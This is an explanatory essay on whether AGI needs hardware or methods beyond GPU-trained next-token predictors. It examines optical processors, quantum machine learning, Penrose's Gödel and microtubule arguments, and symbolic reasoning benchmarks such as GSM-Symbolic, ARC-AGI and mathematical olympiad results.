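Other designs use the *phase* of the light, which is the point its wave has reached in its cycle. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one of the two beams and recombines them. All the light leaves by one exit if there is no delay, but if the delay is half a wavelength, the two beams cancel there and the light leaves by the other exit. A delay of a third of a wavelength sends a quarter of the light to the first exit, so the delay works as an adjustable weight. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by a whole matrix.

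A processor can also give each input its own colour of light, so that many inputs travel through one channel and a detector adds them up. A 2022 review, *Photonic matrix multiplication lights up photonic accelerator and beyond*, found that interferometer meshes are limited in size and that optical computing is generally less accurate than electronic computing. The interferometer chip in *LightIN* (2026) handled 4 × 4 matrices.

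### Costs around the multiplication

Light does the multiplication quickly and with little energy, but the steps before and after it use a lot of energy. The inputs usually come from digital memory, so the processor must convert each one into a voltage and then into light. It then converts each detector reading back into a digital number. A 16 × 16 matrix takes 32 conversions for 256 multiplications, or 8 multiplications per conversion. A 128 × 128 matrix allows 64 per conversion, so optical processors need large matrices to save energy.

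Higher precision also requires more energy. Each extra bit doubles the number of brightness levels a detector has to tell apart, and Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the company's account of its own optical processor, acknowledges that energy use rises exponentially with precision or even faster.

Suppose a detector adds up 128 products, each between 0 and 1, and an 8-bit converter divides the range from 0 to 128 into 256 steps. Each step is 0.5 wide, so the converter can't distinguish a total of 3.1 from one of 3.3. Lightmatter amplifies the signal before conversion to make the steps finer. With fourfold amplification, each step is 0.125 wide, but any total above 32 exceeds the converter's range. This works if totals that large are rare.

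The company also groups numbers into blocks and divides each block by its largest value. For example, the block (0.002, 0.001, −0.0005) becomes (1, 0.5, −0.25), which uses the hardware's full range. Electronics later multiply the result by that value to restore the scale.

A neural network also needs nonlinear steps such as softmax. Beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged, so most designs do these steps in electronics, which often requires more conversions.

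Memory is probably the biggest problem for running language models on optical processors. The Lightmatter processor has four cores that each handle a 128 × 128 matrix, so it can hold about 65,000 weights at a time. To run a 7-billion-parameter model, it would have to load a new set of weights about 107,000 times for each pass through the model. The weights would come from the same kind of memory that GPUs use, which multiplying with light doesn't make faster.

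Lightmatter says that moving data takes at least as much energy and time as computation. If data movement uses half the total energy, a processor whose arithmetic used no energy would save only the other half.

### What optical processors have run

Lightmatter described its processor in the journal *Nature* in April 2025. It ran the image classifier ResNet, the text-reading transformer BERT, and a system that learned to play Atari games. Lightmatter reports accuracy close to that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without retraining the models to suit the hardware. This was an advance, since earlier optical processors had managed only simplified tasks. But BERT is an old and fairly small model that fills in missing words, so it is much easier to run than a modern language model that writes long answers.

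The processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 does 989 trillion at up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion per watt. The number formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures the optical processor is less efficient than the H100, a GPU from 2022. It also needs circuits to stabilise each of its roughly one million optical parts, because they are sensitive to temperature. Physics World reports that the developers think they could enlarge the cores to 512 × 512, which would allow more multiplications for each conversion.

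Microsoft's machine avoids most of the conversions. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which light does the multiplication and analogue electronics do the nonlinear step, then send the result round again. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds. The loop repeats until the values settle, and the machine converts them into digital numbers only at the end.

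Repeating the loop also reduces the effect of noise. For example, the rule s ← 0.5s + 1 settles at 2. If noise pushes s to 2.1, the next rounds bring it back towards 2, first to 2.05 and then to 2.025. This suits networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, such as looped transformers.

The machine has only 16 lamps and 16 detectors, so it holds 256 weights. Kalinin and colleagues reached 4,096 weights, at 9-bit precision, by running 16 small networks one after another. The machine classified small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes slightly more accurately than simple digital networks with the same number of parameters. But in the 256-weight version, about 98% of the network's weights were in digital layers before and after the optical loop.

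The values settle in about 180 nanoseconds, but the machine then spends 6.4 microseconds reading them to average out the noise. The researchers project that a mature version, which nobody has built, would do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, over 100 times as many as leading GPUs. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 1.7 million times as many weights as the largest network they ran.

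Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) built an optical processor with nine inputs and three outputs, which they describe in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. The processor fits in a standard server rack and works with PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks, so a larger version would be easy to use.

Training is harder than running a finished model, because small arithmetic errors can affect every update to the weights. Kalinin and colleagues trained their networks on an ordinary digital computer and then copied the weights to the optical one. If the first AGI were trained on GPUs and then run on optical processors, the recipe reading would still be true, because it concerns the chips used for training.

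### Optical links between GPUs

Light is much more useful today for carrying data than for computing. Data centres have long used optical fibres to connect machines, and companies are now moving the optical parts closer to the chips. Lightmatter itself says that connecting millions of chips is the problem to solve today, and that it is now fully committed to solving it.

Lightmatter reports in *Building What Comes Next* that it showed four racks of production hardware for optical links at a supercomputing conference in 2025, and that one of its links carries eight times as much data in the same space as existing products. These are a vendor's claims, but faster links would help, because large training runs spend much of their time and energy moving data between GPUs.

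Optical links don't count against the recipe reading, because the GPUs at each end still do all the arithmetic. News that AI data centres are "switching to light" is usually about these links, so it is weak evidence that optical processors will replace GPUs.

### Whether AGI needs a different kind of machine

Most computers, including GPUs, keep their data in a memory separate from the circuits that do arithmetic. This layout is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and the delay in moving data between the memory and the circuits is called the *von Neumann bottleneck*. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a MAD Podcast debate between Dettmers and Fu, lists it among the physical limits that Dettmers thinks will hold AI back.

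Someone could go further and argue that AGI requires a machine without this bottleneck, such as an optical or brain-like one. The argument needs two premises:

- Moving data costs a von Neumann machine more than the arithmetic does.
- An AGI would have to move so much data that no affordable von Neumann machine could run it.

The first premise is often true, but it only shows that such machines are inefficient. The conclusion depends on the second premise, which requires an estimate of how much data an AGI would move.

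Suppose an AGI had to read 100 gigabytes of weights for every token. Thirty H100s can together move about 100 trillion bytes per second, enough for 1,000 tokens per second if communication between the chips takes no time. At $3 an hour for each GPU, the system would cost $90 an hour and write far faster than any person, and it could work on several texts each time it read the weights. An AGI that had to read a thousand times as much data would cost $90,000 an hour at the same speed, which few people could afford. So the second premise could be true, but the bottleneck alone doesn't establish it.

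Another objection to the claim that AGI needs optical computing in principle is that a digital computer can simulate an optical one. It only needs to use enough digits to keep its rounding errors smaller than the optical machine's noise. If that noise turned out to be useful, the simulation could add random numbers.

Kalinin and colleagues did this on a small scale when they wrote a digital simulation of their machine to train its networks. For the 256-weight version, the simulation's answers matched the hardware's on 99.8% of the test pictures. A GPU could likewise run any network that an optical processor can run, although it might take more time and energy. If it took a thousand times as much, the optical processor might be the only affordable way to build an AGI, but no optical processor built so far has shown anything close to that advantage.

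This reply assumes that the processor uses light only to carry and combine ordinary numbers. Machines that instead use quantum states of light are quantum computers, and no known method lets a digital computer simulate every large one in a reasonable time.

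## Quantum computers and the claim that minds need quantum physics

People draw two conclusions about AI from the difficulty of simulating large quantum computers. One is that quantum computers would make machine learning faster or cheaper. Even if that is true, models trained on GPUs could still reach AGI without the speedup. The more radical conclusion, which the physicist Roger Penrose defends, is that human understanding depends on quantum effects that no computer can reproduce. If that is true, and AGI needs that kind of understanding, next-token predictors trained on GPUs cannot reach AGI.

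### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and the square of each amplitude is the probability of measuring that result. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other, which is called *interference*.

Suppose an operation turns a qubit that is certain to give 0 into one with an amplitude of about 0.71 for each of the results 0 and 1. Measuring it now would give 0 half the time. If the same operation acts again before anyone measures the qubit, the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. The qubit is then certain to give 0 again. Tossing a coin a second time, by contrast, leaves the result just as random as before.

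A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about a million for 20 qubits. But a measurement returns only one string of n bits, so a quantum computer can't try every answer at once and return the best one. An algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

### Getting data in and answers out

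Much of the hope for quantum machine learning goes back to HHL, a 2009 quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. Under favourable conditions, its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

But writing a million arbitrary numbers into the amplitudes takes roughly a million operations, which cancels the saving. One proposed remedy is quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in a single step. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) treats it as an open question whether a large QRAM will ever be practical. *QRAM* (2023) argues that the work needed to access N bits will probably always grow at least in proportion to N, although many parts of the device could share it.

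Reading out the result is just as hard. Thirty-three qubits have enough amplitudes for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, but each run yields at most 33 bits. At 16 bits per weight, reading out the whole model would take at least 3.4 billion runs.

Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, added up these costs for one proposed training method. It turns 100 steps of gradient descent into a huge system of linear equations, which HHL then solves. They estimated where the quantum computer would overtake an ordinary one:

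- If they counted only the solver, the quantum computer won above about 1,000 parameters.
- Reading out just 100 weights took about 10 billion runs, which moved the crossover to about a million parameters.
- An ordinary computer has no need to solve those equations, because it can just do gradient descent. Against that, the quantum method won only above about 10²⁰ parameters, in runs longer than 10¹⁹ seconds.

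That time is more than 20 times the age of the universe, and the model is about 36 million times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even past the crossover, the saving is at most about a hundredfold, because an ordinary computer still has to calculate the gradients that go into the equations.

The estimate is rough, and some of its assumptions favour quantum computers while others favour ordinary ones. Wolf and colleagues used a slower quantum solver than the original proposal did, because nobody had published detailed resource estimates for the faster one. But they assumed an ordinary computer that does only a billion operations per second, about a millionth of what an H100 can do. They also modelled an image classifier, not a language model. The result shows that an exponential speedup in one step can bring little overall benefit, but it doesn't rule out quantum training in general.

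### Barren plateaus

Researchers can also train a quantum circuit directly, as if it were a neural network. The circuit's operations have adjustable angles in place of weights. The quantum computer runs the circuit, measurements give an estimate of the loss, and an ordinary computer adjusts the angles.

The main obstacle is the *barren plateau*. As Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing*, define it, the loss or its gradient varies less and less as the circuit grows:

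Var(∂loss/∂θ) ≤ C / bⁿ

Here θ is one of the angles, n is the number of qubits, C is a constant, b is a number greater than 1, and the variance is over random settings of the angles. With C = 1 and b = 2, a typical gradient is about 1/32 for 10 qubits and about 1/34,000,000 for 50 qubits.

Small gradients are a problem mainly because the computer can't read them exactly. Each measurement gives a random result, and the error in an average of N measurements shrinks only as 1/√N. Detecting the typical gradient takes about 2ⁿ measurements for n qubits, which is around a thousand for 10 qubits and 10¹⁵ for 50. At a million measurements per second, it would take 36 years to determine whether to increase or decrease a single angle in the 50-qubit circuit.

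Barren plateaus arise because a circuit explores a space with exponentially many dimensions. A designer can avoid them by using fewer layers, building in the symmetries of the task, or starting from carefully chosen angles. But Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) found, in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, that the circuits that provably avoid plateaus mostly do so by staying in a small part of that space, which an ordinary computer can keep track of. In one example from *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026), the state of n qubits never leaves a region with n + 1 dimensions, so describing 50 qubits takes 51 amplitudes instead of about 10¹⁵.

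In every standard design that Cerezo and colleagues examined, an ordinary computer could calculate the loss efficiently, though sometimes only after a quantum computer had supplied some initial data. They don't claim that this is always true, and they constructed an artificial exception. Clever starting points might also work in a circuit that has plateaus elsewhere. Still, *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the burden of proof is now on those who claim a quantum advantage. It cites a large benchmark in which simple classical models often beat quantum ones on small tasks.

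### Where quantum learning does win

The clearest advantages involve *quantum data*, meaning quantum states taken directly from a physical system, such as a sensor, before anyone measures them. A quantum computer can store several of these states and process them together. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) describes proofs that this can take exponentially fewer samples than measuring each state as it arrives, however much ordinary computing follows. The practical uses are still unclear, according to the paper. Text, images and code are not quantum data, so these proofs don't apply to language models.

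The most striking experiment on ordinary data is in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, by Huang, Broughton and colleagues at Google (2025). They used a quantum processor with up to 68 qubits to generate strings of bits with the same statistics as a training set. An ordinary computer could train the model, but as the model grows, only a quantum computer can feasibly generate new strings from it. Transformers trained on the same data did about as well at small sizes but worse at larger ones.

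However, the strings came from an artificial distribution that the researchers built from a quantum circuit. Ordinary computers could still handle the 68-qubit version, and the claim for larger versions relies on a mapping to data from an earlier experiment. Nobody has shown that human language has this kind of structure, and the researchers say that finding useful data with it is still to be done.

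Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, come closest to showing an advantage on everyday data. They proved that a small quantum computer can classify items, or summarise them with fewer numbers, using exponentially less memory than any ordinary machine that reads the same stream of samples. Their method also avoids the loading problem, because it never stores the dataset. The computer uses each sample to rotate one part of the quantum state by a tiny angle, then discards the sample. With 1,000 possible items and 100,000 samples, each item appears about 100 times, so each appearance can contribute a hundredth of the half-turn that the algorithm needs.

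For film reviews and data on gene activity in cells, the method was estimated to need between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of the memory of the ordinary methods tested, using fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits. These figures come from calculations on ordinary computers, not from a quantum experiment.

The quantum computer's advantage is in memory, and it mostly disappears if an ordinary computer can store the data. The running times are then comparable, and the ordinary computer may be faster in practice. Olmo 3's 6 trillion training tokens take up about 24 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a few hard drives. The theorems cover linear equations, simple classifiers and summaries, but not next-token prediction.

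Tomašev and colleagues expect quantum computers to first be of real use to AI by generating training data about molecules and materials. A model trained on such data would still run on GPUs, so it would fit the recipe reading.

### How many error-corrected qubits exist

Heat, vibration and other noise easily disturb qubits. Engineers therefore spread the information in one *logical* qubit across several physical ones, so that the computer can detect or repair errors. Counts of logical qubits are hard to compare because some codes repair errors, while others only detect them and the computer has to discard any run with a detected error.

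The largest recent count of logical qubits is 70, in a July announcement from IBM (2026). The machine did 2,415 operations on pairs of logical qubits and spent about 15 minutes on a sampling problem that leading classical methods could not solve in a feasible time. The announcement mentions both correcting and detecting errors, whereas Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits can only detect them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run algorithms, including HHL, on error-corrected qubits. The largest run used 12 of these qubits and left some steps of the computation unprotected.

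The best-protected qubits are fewer still. Quantinuum's Helios stored information with about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that each logical qubit took up to 37 physical ones. Helios has 98 physical qubits, enough for two logical qubits of that size. Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion would need about 30,000 physical qubits.

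IBM's 70 qubits are more than Zhao and colleagues need for film reviews, but the number of operations matters too. A program with one operation for each of a million samples would be about 400 times as long as IBM's run.

### A quantum circuit inside a language model

In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) replaced 8 of the 48 blocks of a Qwen large language model with a small quantum module. The model has 30 billion parameters, and the removed blocks held about 16% of them. The module has 145,281 trainable parameters and divides the 2,048 numbers that represent a token among 32 circuits of 8 qubits each. With the module in place, the model's perplexity stayed within about 1% of the original. The researchers trained the module on ordinary computers, then ran its circuits on an IBM quantum processor for two short pieces of text.

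The quantum part probably accounts for little of this saving. An ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters did a few percent better in almost every comparison. In some tests, the module improved when the researchers removed the operations that link its qubits, or set the circuits' angles at random and left them untrained. Large transformers have a lot of redundancy, so a small module can often replace several blocks. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage, and circuits of 8 qubits are easy to simulate.

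So no result so far gives a reason to expect that a language model would learn more, or more cheaply, on a quantum computer.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's claim doesn't depend on how well quantum computers work. The philosopher John Lucas presented an early version of the argument in 1959, and Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It concerns *formal systems*, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could print out every theorem in turn. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The argument goes:

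1. No consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931.
2. For any such system, F, a human mathematician can construct a statement that F can't prove, and can see that it is true.
3. If the mathematician's reasoning were a computation, some formal system F would capture all of it.
4. But the mathematician can see the truth of a statement that this F can't prove, so F doesn't capture all of it.
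5. Human mathematical understanding is therefore not a computation.

The statement in step 2, usually called G, is a claim about whole numbers that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F proved G, F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

Most experts reject the argument. The standard reply is that the mathematician can see only that *if F is consistent, then G is true*, and F can prove that too. F can't prove its own consistency, so to do better than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe all of the mathematician's own reasoning, and people can't know that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed obvious to him, until Bertrand Russell showed in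 1902 that they contradicted each other.

Penrose answers that mathematicians find and correct such mistakes, so the argument should apply to what they accept after careful checking. This works only if checking guarantees consistency, and Frege's inconsistent beliefs had seemed well checked. A complete description of someone's reasoning might also be too long and complicated for them to recognise, let alone check. The argument then shows only that if people are computations, they can't know both which computation they are and that it is consistent.

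AGI has to match skilled people, who guess and make mistakes, so it doesn't need infallible insight. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a program that is allowed to guess can assert the unprovable sentence G as easily as a person can. AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Why Penrose needs new physics

If the argument worked, it would rule out quantum computers too. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by storing all its amplitudes and updating them at each step. For 60 qubits at 16 bytes per amplitude, this takes about 18 million terabytes, which is infeasible. But whether something is computable doesn't depend on how much time or memory it takes. A standard quantum computer can compute some things much faster, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough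 time and memory.

Penrose accepts this and proposes a change to physics. In standard quantum theory, a system can be in a *superposition*, with amplitudes for several states at once, until a measurement leaves only one. Penrose thinks gravity makes superpositions collapse by themselves after a time of about

τ = ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass involved and the distance between its possible positions. A superposed electron would last practically for ever, and a superposed cat would collapse almost at once. Penrose also suggests that no algorithm can calculate the outcome of a collapse. Nobody has observed this kind of collapse, and even if it happens, its outcomes could be random, which would not help anyone to see mathematical truths.

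### Microtubules and the warm brain

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses these collapses, in a theory called *orchestrated objective reduction*, or Orch-OR. The collapses would happen in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that form part of a neuron's internal skeleton. Each protein in a tube's wall would be in a superposition of two shapes and act as a qubit. Many proteins would compute together until gravity made their superposition collapse, and each collapse would be a moment of consciousness. In one version, this happens about every 25 milliseconds, in time with a known brain rhythm.

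However, the brain is warm and wet, and collisions with nearby molecules and ions destroy superpositions, a process called *decoherence*. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that decoherence would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the brain processes involved in thinking take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. Even the slowest decoherence in that range would be ten billion times faster than the fastest of these processes.

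Hameroff and two colleagues replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs and that his formula behaved wrongly at low temperatures. Their corrected calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, at least 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. They argued that ordered water and other shielding around the microtubules could extend this time to 25 milliseconds. *Quantum Models of Mind*, from 2004, found that the reply also made a mistake about temperature.

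Recent experiments have made quantum effects in microtubules more plausible, but they haven't shown that microtubules do quantum computing. In 2024, researchers reported that networks of one amino acid in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that survives at room temperature. The same year, another group gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they could do so without long-lived superposition. An underground experiment in Italy looked for the faint radiation that one simple version of gravitational collapse predicts and didn't find it. Penrose's supporters reply that his version doesn't predict any.

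An intermediate possibility is that the brain is an ordinary quantum computer, with no new physics, that does some essential task exponentially faster than a GPU could. AGI would then be computable but perhaps impractical on GPUs, which would make the recipe reading false. However, nobody has identified a cognitive task that needs such a speedup, and models on GPUs already do many of the tasks that once seemed most likely to need one, including advanced mathematics.

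## Symbolic reasoning inside and outside the model

Language models proved several famous theorems in 2026, and a program called Lean checked many of the proofs. Lean follows fixed logical rules and contains no neural network. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that general intelligence needs explicit rules of this kind, because networks trained on examples don't learn to follow rules reliably. His claim is harder to test than the claims for quantum or optical computing, because the leading models already use symbolic programs.

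### Rules that work for any value

A symbolic system stores a rule with variables in it and applies the rule exactly, whatever values the variables take. Long multiplication works like this. At each step, a is a digit of one number, b is a digit of the other, and c is the amount carried from the step before:

a × b + c = 10c′ + d

At each step, the rule is to write down the last digit of the result, d, and carry the rest, c′. For 47 × 6, the first step is 7 × 6 + 0 = 42, so 2 is written down and 4 is carried. The second step is 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, which gives 282. For 47 × 36, the same rule also gives 47 × 3 = 141. Shifting that one place makes 1,410, and adding 282 makes 1,692. The rule doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, so a short program can multiply 400-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones.

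A network that learns from examples may learn a pattern that only resembles the rule. When multiplying two 20-digit numbers, for example, it can get the first and last digits of the product right and the middle ones wrong. The last digit depends on one pair of digits, and the first few depend mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers, but a middle digit can depend on 20 pairs, plus everything carried from the columns to the right.

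Marcus gave a simpler example in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, such as 0110. When he gave it 1111, it answered 1110, whereas most people would have guessed that the rule was to copy the input. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so training had only adjusted the weights for that output to keep it off.

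That network had separate weights for each position. An attention layer can copy whichever token it attends to, which is much closer to using a variable. So a transformer can represent some rules of this kind. The dispute is about how reliably a trained one follows them with unfamiliar values or longer problems.

### Marcus, Chollet and the bitter lesson

Marcus wants hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical AI techniques help with planning and reasoning. He now thinks the industry has started to follow this advice. In an April 2026 post, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he counts Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic, along with any model that calls a code interpreter. But he considers this only a first step and also wants systems with explicit knowledge and models of the world.

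François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his view, deep learning is good at filling in between examples it has seen but struggles with problems that need a new combination of steps. He proposes solving each new problem by searching for a short program, with a neural network guiding the search. With 50 basic operations, there are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, possible six-step programs. A network that narrowed each step to three plausible operations would leave only 729 programs to try. In 2025 Chollet co-founded the company Ndea to build such systems.

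Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the usual reply to proposals for building in symbolic reasoning. It argues that, over 70 years of AI research, methods that build in human knowledge have helped at first and then lost to general methods that improve with more computing. Chess programmers tried to encode what grandmasters know, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. Sutton gives similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

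Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names learning and search as the two methods that improve with more computing power. Search is a classical symbolic technique, so the lesson counts against hand-written expertise more than against symbols. Chollet's approach could be consistent with the lesson if it kept improving with more computing power. Sutton also doubts that learning from human text leads to general intelligence at all, so he does not support the recipe of training next-token predictors on it.

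### Two experiments from Apple

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple tested whether models that do well on school maths problems have learned the underlying rules. They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates, with variables for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the strongest models' scores fell very little. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

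Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, by up to 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

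Critics replied that some of the variation between versions was probably due to chance. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems will typically score about 3 points above or below 90 on any one set. Pupils also learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, so the kiwi question partly tests whether a model can guess what the questioner wants. Still, chance can't explain a 65-point drop, and those models were clearly matching familiar patterns some of the time.

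Apple's second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), used puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

The researchers compared models with and without chain of thought. On the smallest puzzles, the models without it did as well or better, but on medium ones it helped. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost never with ten. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

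One reply was that the models had run out of output tokens, since they could write at most 64,000. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a 15-disk solution takes about 330,000. The limit explains the failures from about 13 disks upwards, but not those at ten disks, where the moves take only about 10,000 tokens.

Another reply concerned a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. This was a mistake, but the models also failed on a solvable version with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

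In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus defends the Apple paper and points out that its most widely shared rebuttal was an AI-generated joke full of errors. He also cites a 2026 Tufts University experiment in which robots had to solve a version of the puzzle with blocks. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used about a hundredth of the energy. However, Marcus acknowledges that its designers built it for this one purpose.

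Two other results weaken the case that failures on the Tower of Hanoi show a fundamental limit. Models that couldn't list the moves for 15 disks could write a correct program to print them, so they could produce the rule but couldn't carry it out themselves for thousands of steps. The voting system that completed a million steps without an error was solving the same puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models chose every move, while an ordinary program passed the position from one call to the next and counted the votes.

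### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet designed ARC to resist memorisation, because each puzzle has its own rule. There have been three versions so far, and models have done badly on each one at first:

| Test | Early score of a leading model | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | under 5% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

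At first, the evidence supported Chollet. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, then ran them all and kept those that reproduced the example grids. This raised GPT-4o's score from about 5% to about 43%, so most of the successes depended on running and testing explicit programs.

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% by writing out long chains of thought. Chollet called this a genuine advance and suggested that o3 was searching through programs written in natural language. OpenAI's researchers described it as a language model trained with more reinforcement learning. Both descriptions could be accurate, in which case a next-token predictor learned to do the kind of search Chollet wanted without anyone adding a separate search engine.

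Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on software that gave the model a better memory but contained no rules for solving the games.

### From formal proof to ordinary language

Mathematics is the best place to compare the two approaches, because researchers have tried to prove theorems both with and without symbolic engines. In Lean, the user starts with a statement to prove and applies *tactics*, which break the current goal into simpler ones, until none are left. Lean then builds a complete proof from these steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, stresses that users only have to trust the kernel, because it rejects a wrong proof no matter what software produced it.

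OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, from 2022, describes an early language model that wrote proofs for Lean. One problem was to show that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n! is always a perfect square. The expression simplifies to (n + 2)(n + 1) − (n + 1), which is (n + 1)². The model had to guess the square root, n + 1, and Lean's algebra tactics did the exact calculation to confirm it. OpenAI then trained the model on the proofs it had found so that it could try harder problems. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2% of a set of school competition problems, up from the previous record of 29.3%.

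Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, relied more on its symbolic part. A hand-built engine deduced everything it could from a diagram. When it could deduce nothing more, a language model generated a new point or line to add, and the engine ran again. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 14 for the engine alone.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, used Lean for algebra and number theory. AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), AlphaProof trained by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements. While working on a hard problem, it also generated and learned from millions of similar ones. People had to translate the Olympiad problems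 into Lean first, and some solutions took days.

In 2025, Google DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that writes in ordinary language, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems within the time limit, as did an OpenAI model. A mathematician quoted in Dong-A Ilbo said Deep Think is faster than AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier system, because it can cite a known theorem, while AlphaProof has to prove any theorem that isn't in the library of Lean, the formal proof language it uses.

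Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* warns against reading too much into these scores. Such models often write many solutions and submit the one they judge best, which contestants can't do. The Olympiad's president also said that the organisers couldn't verify the companies' methods or how much computing they had used. These are good objections to comparing the models with teenagers, but they matter less here because a model can choose among its own solutions without a symbolic engine.

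In this contest, a general model without formal proof beat the previous year's specialised system. The bitter lesson would predict this result, although the 2025 models were also newer and the problems were different.

### Who did what in the mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One version says that the number of primes up to n is close to the number expected if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, with an error not much larger than √n. Up to a million, this estimate is off by about 130, while √n is 1,000. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

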